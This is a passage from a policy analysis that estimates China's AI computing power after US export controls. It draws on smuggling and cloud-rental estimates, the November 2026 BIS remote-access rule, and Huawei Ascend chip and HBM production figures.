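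Claims about Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary even more. Jensen Huang, describing the position after the H20 ban, has said that the controls took Nvidia from a near monopoly in AI data-centre chips to effectively nothing. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55% for 2025. Her figure includes H20 sales from the first months of the year, which explains part of the difference. Wang may also be counting chips that Nvidia did not sell to China directly.

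### When legal supply fell

China's legal purchases of computing power did not fall until April 2025. China bought about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s in the year to October 2023. Over the next 18 months it bought about 245,000 H100e of H20s and MI308Xs, or roughly 163,000 a year. After that, legal supply was close to zero for more than a year.

China's share fell earlier, because everyone else's purchases kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that A800 and H800 sales came to 66,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2023, or 19% of all the AI computing power Nvidia sold. That figure depends partly on the share of revenue Epoch AI assumed came from these chips. H20 sales then averaged around 40,000 H100e a quarter, or about 5% of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024. The October 2023 rules therefore seem to have cut China's legal share of Nvidia's new computing power by about three-quarters,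 even though the amount China bought hardly changed.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell much less over the same period, from 20% to 19% by customers' headquarters and from 17% to 13% on the older basis. Chinese customers were paying much more for each unit of rated arithmetic performance, partly because they valued the H20's memory.

After April 2025, legal imports were a tiny share of the computing power added worldwide by any count in H100e. Even if the H20 sold at twice its average rate in its last full quarter, legal imports in 2025 were well under 1% of the total. The H200 sales of late 2026 did not change that, because $2.4 billion could have bought at most 210,000 H100e, about 0.6% of the additions expected for the year. Many of those chips may never have left Hong Kong.

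China's legal share of computing power for training collapsed after October 2023, but its share for running models may not have fallen at all until Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. If an H20 is worth a full H100 for running models, China was legally buying the equivalent of 250,000 to 300,000 H100s a quarter until then. That would be about a quarter of Nvidia's output in the third quarter of 2024, if Nvidia's other chips were worth their rated speed for running models.

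## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

If the middle estimates are right, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad replaced about half of the computing power China lost from legal imports in 2024 and 2025. Rental contributed more than smuggling, though it adds only to accessible compute. No company reports either quantity, so researchers estimate both from court cases, press investigations and assumptions about how much remains undiscovered, and their ranges are wide.

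### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle chips before late 2023, because they could legally buy the A800 and H800. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged at the time that smuggling was fairly small but would probably grow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute had reached about 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of all AI compute sold worldwide and more than the 460,000 H100e that China had legally bought from American companies since 2020.

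Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain outside China and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases with a combined 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e.

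Prosecutors have not yet proven many of these allegations in court, and a chip missing from a data centre in Malaysia isn't necessarily in China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI varies the Supermicro figure between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips. It also assumes that the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate.

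Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that the public allegations cover a median of 25% of all diversion, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. The median is based partly on research into tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects chip diversion to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because catching one seller also exposes that seller's earlier shipments.

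A rough calculation shows how much depends on this one number. With the midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed and 80% accuracy, the 282,000 H100e of allegations shrink to about 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total:

| Share of diversion that investigators detected | Implied total through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 50% | 310,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
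| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies every input, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces almost the same range, so better evidence about the known cases would hardly narrow it. New cases might not narrow it either, because another large indictment could mean that there is more smuggling than researchers thought or that investigators find a larger share of it.

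Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. For most of the period, it assumes each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

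Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and averaging the pair, with more weight on diversion. An extreme value from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other, so the combined range is narrower than either original. Because both distributions have long upper tails, averaging also raises the median, which is why the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate.

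The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both estimates use five of the same alleged cases, and the resale evidence includes $1 billion of sales, reported by the Financial Times, that may overlap with the Supermicro servers. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Other estimates of smuggling

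CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

These estimates agree better on the number of chips than on their computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 smuggled chips, equal to 480,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000, equal to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger proportion of H100s. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the assumed mix greatly affects the total. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip in mid-2025, which gives some support to Epoch AI's assumption.

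The estimates share much of their evidence, so their similar totals support each other less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based its resale method on the same CNAS work. Both also relied on the Supermicro case. When that case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Counting smuggled chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) probably overstates how useful they are for training large models. Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and ChinaTalk leaves open how well other engineers could repair one. Many of the sales journalists documented were also small. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far fewer than a leading training cluster needs.

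### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but data centres in the region could also rent them to Chinese companies without moving them.

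In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for individual projects, the most uncertain being a cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share in Johor, Malaysia. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals, just as the smuggling estimates use a detection rate to account for undetected smuggling. Data from the four major American cloud companies could replace much of this guesswork, but none of them would tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power serves Chinese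 customers.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set bounds instead. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million. Removing the capacity that cloud companies had reserved for the leading American AI developers left about 11 million, and a further correction for buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" left about 9 million.

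Chinese companies could be renting 9 million H100e only if they rented nearly all the AI compute on the commercial market. King's lower bound of 670,000, built from reported rentals, is much more informative, and she considers it the more likely figure if the reports are accurate. It could still be too low because it leaves out contracts that journalists haven't found. ChinaTalk's higher median includes an allowance for those contracts.

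An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put rental at a similar level, about 1 million H100e for 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that relays the South China Morning Post, reports this figure. Hindustan Times reports that rental was nearly a quarter of China's supply and that smuggled chips provided a further fifth. These figures imply a total supply of a little over 4 million H100e, including 800,000 to 900,000 from smuggled chips.

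ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that rental provides about a fifth of China's compute, compared with more than a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. The November estimate uses a new model, and the share also depends on how many chips China has at home, so the lower figure doesn't show that Chinese companies were renting less.

Rented chips matter more for the most advanced models than their share of the total suggests, because they run in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. When ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training such models, the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. Those developers could only have got such chips by renting them or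 through smuggling.

In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use foreign data centres for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That doubt seems mistaken. The chips training a model have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia. Engineers in China can start the job and collect the finished model over an ordinary connection.

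A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, rather than counting chips, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Smuggling and rental make up just over half of ChinaTalk's April total, so a much lower result would have cast doubt on those two estimates. This is only weak support, because the author describes the method as less precise and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

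### Why rental differs from ownership

When new supply stops, a company that owns its chips keeps them and its share of the world's computing power shrinks gradually as the world's stock grows, but a company that rents loses its compute as soon as access ends. Based on ChinaTalk's April figures, ending all rental would have immediately cut China's accessible compute from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million, or by more than a third. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, stopping all new supply would take about six months to reduce China's share that much.

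The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years. These contracts secure the capacity against other customers, but the US government could still restrict access. If it did, Chinese companies would keep what they had already made, including models trained on rented chips.

Rental also makes it easy to count the same compute twice. An American company's chips in Malaysia count as American by ownership and Malaysian by location, and while ByteDance rents them, they also count towards China's accessible compute. The sum of every country's accessible compute could therefore exceed the world's total.

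### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, released a rule against large-scale rental. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

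The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk calculates that this is roughly 760 H100s, less than 0.1% of what Chinese companies are thought to rent. Data centres that share work are counted together towards the threshold, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

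The rule covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre received its chips lawfully and later starts providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date.

Under the BIS text, the penalty for these existing providers is "future export restrictions". A provider that ignores the deadline may therefore lose access to new American chips, but the passage does not order it to switch off the chips it has. The threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less serious for one that already has enough chips for its Chinese customers.

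The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies and online retailers use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all run large recommender systems, so they may be able to continue some of their rentals legally. The same chips can also train language models, so BIS would need to know what a customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies.

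To curb smuggling, the rule also requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, according to National Law Review. A rule issued that month barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now interprets those words to include rental. This is hard to reconcile with earlier BIS guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because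 it thought it needed a new law. For most of the time that rental was growing, companies had good reason to think it was legal.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because existing providers have until February to apply. BIS will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding them, so the government could approve many or almost none. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as not covering data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this. It is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Tencent expects the rule to delay its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

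### How much of the gap the leaks filled

To measure the gap, we need to know what China would have received without the tighter rules. Shortly before the October 2023 restrictions, China was legally buying about 19% of the AI computing power that Nvidia sold. If the world's stock tripled in 2024, as it did in 2025, buyers worldwide added about 18 million H100e over the two years. The middle estimates for China then compare as follows:

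| Source of compute, 2024 and 2025 | H100e | Share of world additions |
|---|---|---|
| A constant 19% share | 3.4 million | 19% |
| Legal imports | 0.25 million | 1.4% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.64 million | 3.6% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 5.8% |

China's legal imports were about 3.1 million H100e less than it needed to keep its share constant. Smuggling filled about a fifth of that shortfall. Smuggling and rental together filled just over half, or about two-fifths using King's lower figure for rental. The amount smuggled is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's range corresponds to between about 9% and 50% of the shortfall.

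The 19% benchmark probably overstates the gap. It was China's share of Nvidia's sales, and China's share of all AI chips was lower because Google and Amazon kept most of theirs for their own data centres. Smuggled chips and rented computing may therefore have filled more than half of the gap. However, the rental figure dates from April 2026 and may include some capacity that opened after the end of 2025, which would overstate how much of the gap rentals filled.

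Smuggling left most of the gap in computing power located in China, unless Chinese-made chips filled it. If China's share also includes computing power that Chinese users rent abroad, smuggling and renting together were large enough to delay the predicted fall in that share considerably.

Smuggling began to make up for some of China's lost share in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about 27% of that year's smuggling to the third quarter, or around 43,000 H100 equivalents. China bought about as much computing power in H20s that quarter. Legal and smuggled chips together came to about 10% of Nvidia's output in the quarter, compared with 5% from legal sales alone and 19% a year earlier, so smuggling made up for a little over a third of the lost share.

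Epoch AI estimates that smuggling then tripled, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The computing power added worldwide each year also roughly tripled, so smuggled chips made up about 3.5% of it in both years. To keep that share in 2026, smugglers would have to bring in about 1.2 million H100e, nearly twice their total for all previous years.

Smuggling probably hasn't kept pace. The Institute for Progress figures imply that a cumulative total of 800,000 to 900,000 H100e had been smuggled by October 2026, only 140,000 to 240,000 more than Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025. The two studies may use different methods, so the difference is a poor measure of one year's smuggling, but the true increase would have to be at least five times larger for smuggling to have kept pace. Epoch AI also expected that the recent exposure of several large operations might reduce the flow. According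 to Hindustan Times, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips, which may make smuggling harder still.

Rented computing was more likely to keep up. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that it would grow from about 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. That is slightly slower than the tripling of the world's stock in 2025, but CNA reports that it would still have brought rental to roughly a third of China's AI compute. The expansion depends on new chips reaching foreign data centres, and every shipment for a large Chinese customer now needs an American licence.

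## Chinese-made chips: how many, how good and how soon

Chinese-designed chips offset a little under a third of the shortfall in legal imports that the controls caused in China in 2024 and 2025, which was about 3.1 million H100e. Many of these chips contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated the total supply of Chinese-designed chips at about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is about 5% of the computing power the world added in 2024 and 2025, though this share is probably slightly too high because some of the chips may predate 2024.

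| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

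Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese-made chips and more than three-quarters of their computing power. The other makers together sold nearly as many chips, but theirs were weaker on average. Matching the rated speed of one H100, for example, takes almost eight Kunlunxin chips. Some of the smaller makers' figures stop in mid-2025, so their total is somewhat too low. ChinaTalk considers these counts more reliable than its estimates of smuggling and rental because they come largely from company reports. It is less sure that the chips run at their rated speed.

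### How a chip gets made

Making an AI chip takes four steps. One company designs the processor, a factory prints it on a silicon wafer, a memory maker supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging firm joins processor and memory into one device. American controls hurt China most at the printing and memory steps.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping the controls, explains that US rules bar Chinese companies from using foreign factories for advanced AI chips. Huawei designs its own Ascend processors but can't legally have TSMC make them, so it depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

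SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It uses an older kind and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. In a study of Huawei published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

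Errors matter more on big processors. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the fraction of processors without a defect is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the processor's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 mm² with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² processors would work.

The formula also explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than the 910C it succeeds. Both chips contain two pieces of silicon (dies), each about 665 mm² in the 910C and about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would be less powerful. McGuire sees the drop in power as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling.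 Epoch AI has a similar explanation. It thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it was moving from TSMC's silicon to that of SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

HBM is even harder for China to make. The manufacturer grinds memory wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacks the pieces, and connects them through vertical channels filled with metal. The United States restricted sales of finished HBM to China in December 2024. It also restricts sales of the machines that fill the channels and some of the machines that carve them. The rules cover carving machines from the American company Lam Research but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron. They also do not cover the machines that cut, align and bond the layers.

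China is least constrained in packaging. Chinese firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the bonding tools. Huawei seems to be designing its memory to take advantage of this strength. It plans to present its own memory design at an engineering conference in 2027, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The article describes Huawei bonding whole wafers face to face instead of using the usual vertical channels. If that description is right, the design relies more on machines that China can buy and less on machines it can't, though the bonding has to be extremely precise, which may lower the yield.

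### A fourfold gap times a sevenfold gap

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the same figure for 2026 as Huawei's own expectation. Doubling output in a year would be impressive, but Nvidia will sell about four times as many chips, and each of them is much faster:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
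|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each is less powerful, so their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even with the figures most favorable to Huawei in Epoch AI's ranges, it would reach only 6%. To match Nvidia with chips of this quality, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of them in a year.

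Huawei's share of the world's new computing power is probably falling even as it makes more chips. If its 2025 chips were mostly 910Cs, they came to between 530,000 and 630,000 H100e, or 4 to 5% of the roughly 13 million H100e that the world added that year. Its projected 880,000 H100e in 2026 would be under 3% of the 33 million expected worldwide. Huawei would make nearly twice as many chips, but the average chip would be weaker, and purchases of other chips would grow faster.

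McGuire reached a similar answer nine months earlier from quite different assumptions about volume. In his median case, Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, giving it under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027. His aggressive case doubled those volumes, which raised Huawei's figure to 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 800,000 chips in that case for 2025 were twice the highest public estimate and four times the US Commerce Department's figure, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000. People who favour the controls underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of two or more, but this made little difference to the conclusion because Nvidia's lead was so large.

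All these figures use rated speed. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek that a 910C does about 60% as much work as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. If that holds generally, a count in H100e overstates the 910C's real output by about a third.

Huawei's 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, compares better with Nvidia's B300 on memory than on arithmetic. It has half the memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost around $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which would make the two equal in bandwidth per dollar. But in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. At that price the 950DT provides a little over half as much bandwidth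 per dollar as a B300, and about a sixth as much arithmetic. Huawei had raised its quotes by 20 to 50% in two months because HBM had become so expensive, and Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

These chips are only partly domestic. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, according to Epoch AI. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the rules.

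Three million TSMC dies would have been enough for every Ascend chip in ChinaTalk's count. The 910C needs two dies and the 910B needs one, so 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs used about 1.9 million dies, or 2.4 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. SMIC may still have made some of the dies, and some of TSMC's may have been faulty. But Huawei's output up to the end of 2025 is very weak evidence of how many chips China could make alone.

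Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's 910B chip uses four stacks and its 910C uses eight. Allowing for packaging failures, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. It adds enough stock for another 150,000 chips, which Huawei could save by using smuggled memory in 2025, and expects the whole stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026.

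Its estimate for 2026 therefore depends on four supplies of memory. The H100e figures here are approximate and follow from the chips' rated speeds:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Stockpiled South Korean HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

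Chips using stockpiled and smuggled memory would account for over 40% of Huawei's computing power this year, and chips using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 14%. The smuggling figure is close to a guess, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in revenue at two memory distributors and asks readers to treat it as a scenario.

### Why output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will need Chinese HBM, and almost all of it will have to come from CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates CXMT was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and adds a small amount from a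 second supplier, XMC.

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The 2028 figure is just under a million H100e, hardly more than Huawei will make this year with foreign help. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei solved its memory shortage, it would still be limited by SMIC's older process.

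Smuggling would make little difference. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

However, the 1% figure leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, which is already half of Huawei's production. With those chips included, Chinese memory could support about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI leaves them out because Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but a company that can't get HBM may well change its plans. The 2026 estimate also depends on two assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, which together reduce the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM fourfold.

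More recent reporting suggests Epoch AI may have been too hopeful about HBM. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM but hadn't named the manufacturer. If the Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips doesn't arrive this year, Huawei's total falls to about 760,000 H100e. September's price increases also fit a shortage better than a successful expansion.

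### More optimistic forecasts

Huawei expects to do much better. It plans to double the performance of each chip in 2027 and again in 2028. The Russian article on its memory design puts the release of the 2027 chip, the Ascend 960, in the first quarter, while McGuire put it in the fourth. Huawei also plans to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. One of its new systems connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

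Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with these large systems, but their chips don't work together as well as the number suggests. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once. In Huawei's system, data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can get congested, so the software has to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips. Linking chips also doesn't increase how many Huawei can make.

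Huawei's most ambitious plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another. By 2031, it aims to use stacking to match the transistor density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's. Both dies in a stack must work, so the yields multiply. About half of stacks would work if made from the phone chip in Epoch AI's example, but only about 1% if made from 800 mm² processors. Huawei has started with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to ship a stacked chip in 2028.

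The case for faster growth in memory is stronger. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times what it had been a year earlier, and its share of the world market for ordinary memory rose from 5% to 9%, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT also raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July, and Morgan Stanley thinks it could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world total. CXMT has the money to expand, but its profits come from ordinary memory, so moving wafers to HBM means giving up some of that profit. The Korea Times also still lists HBM, yields and equipment among CXMT's weaknesses.

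Epoch AI considered a very fast expansion in which Chinese factories would process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some published estimates, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That increase would matter for China's share of the world's computing power, but it would come years after October 2027, the latest date for the prediction to come true.

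### Horinger, building by building

Satellite images give a check on when Huawei's chips actually start work. Huawei owns a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows its construction:

| Date | What happened | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing began | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building running | 41,000 |
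| August 2026 | Third building running | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Fourth building running | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | Fifth building running | 141,000 |

The first working building took 20 months to complete from bare ground. Capacity then more than quadrupled in 14 months. This was faster than the world's stock was growing, but fast growth is easy for a site that starts with one building. The next step will be slower, because only one more building was under construction in August.

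Nobody outside Huawei can count the chips inside its data centers. Epoch AI uses the cooling fans and the cars parked in front to judge whether a building is running. It estimates the computing power from the building's cooling capacity, the efficiency of the chips it thinks Huawei used, and a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. Its dates for when buildings began running are therefore more reliable than its estimates of their computing power.

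The Horinger site is large for China but modest by American standards. Huawei added 62,000 H100e there between June 2025 and August 2026, equal to about 7% of the company's estimated production for 2026. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. That is more than three times what Horinger had eight months later.

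### Running models came first

Chinese chips have taken over running models (inference) much sooner than training them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference but struggling with training. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also favors inference. Huawei built the 950PR for the part of inference that processes prompts, which depends less on memory, so the chip can use slower memory.

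The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each Ascend 950DT chip, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. That matched smaller models running on Nvidia's GB300, a chip with twice the memory bandwidth and nearly eight times the peak arithmetic speed. The figures are MiniMax's own and Global Times is a state newspaper, so they call for some caution. Such comparisons also depend heavily on the software used. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one piece of software and 9,228 with another. MiniMax may have done excellent engineering, or it may have compared its work with Nvidia chips that were running badly.

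Getting a model to run on these chips still takes effort. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, explains that a popular program for serving models needs a separate version for Huawei's hardware, and that this version lacks some of the features available on Nvidia's. More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a small SenseTime model the day it came out in November 2026, but Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* also cites a government research academy's warning that moving models between different chips is costly.

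### Who has trained on Chinese chips

A claim that a company trained a model on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, can refer to either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and it uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Post-training refines the pretrained model and usually needs far less computing power.

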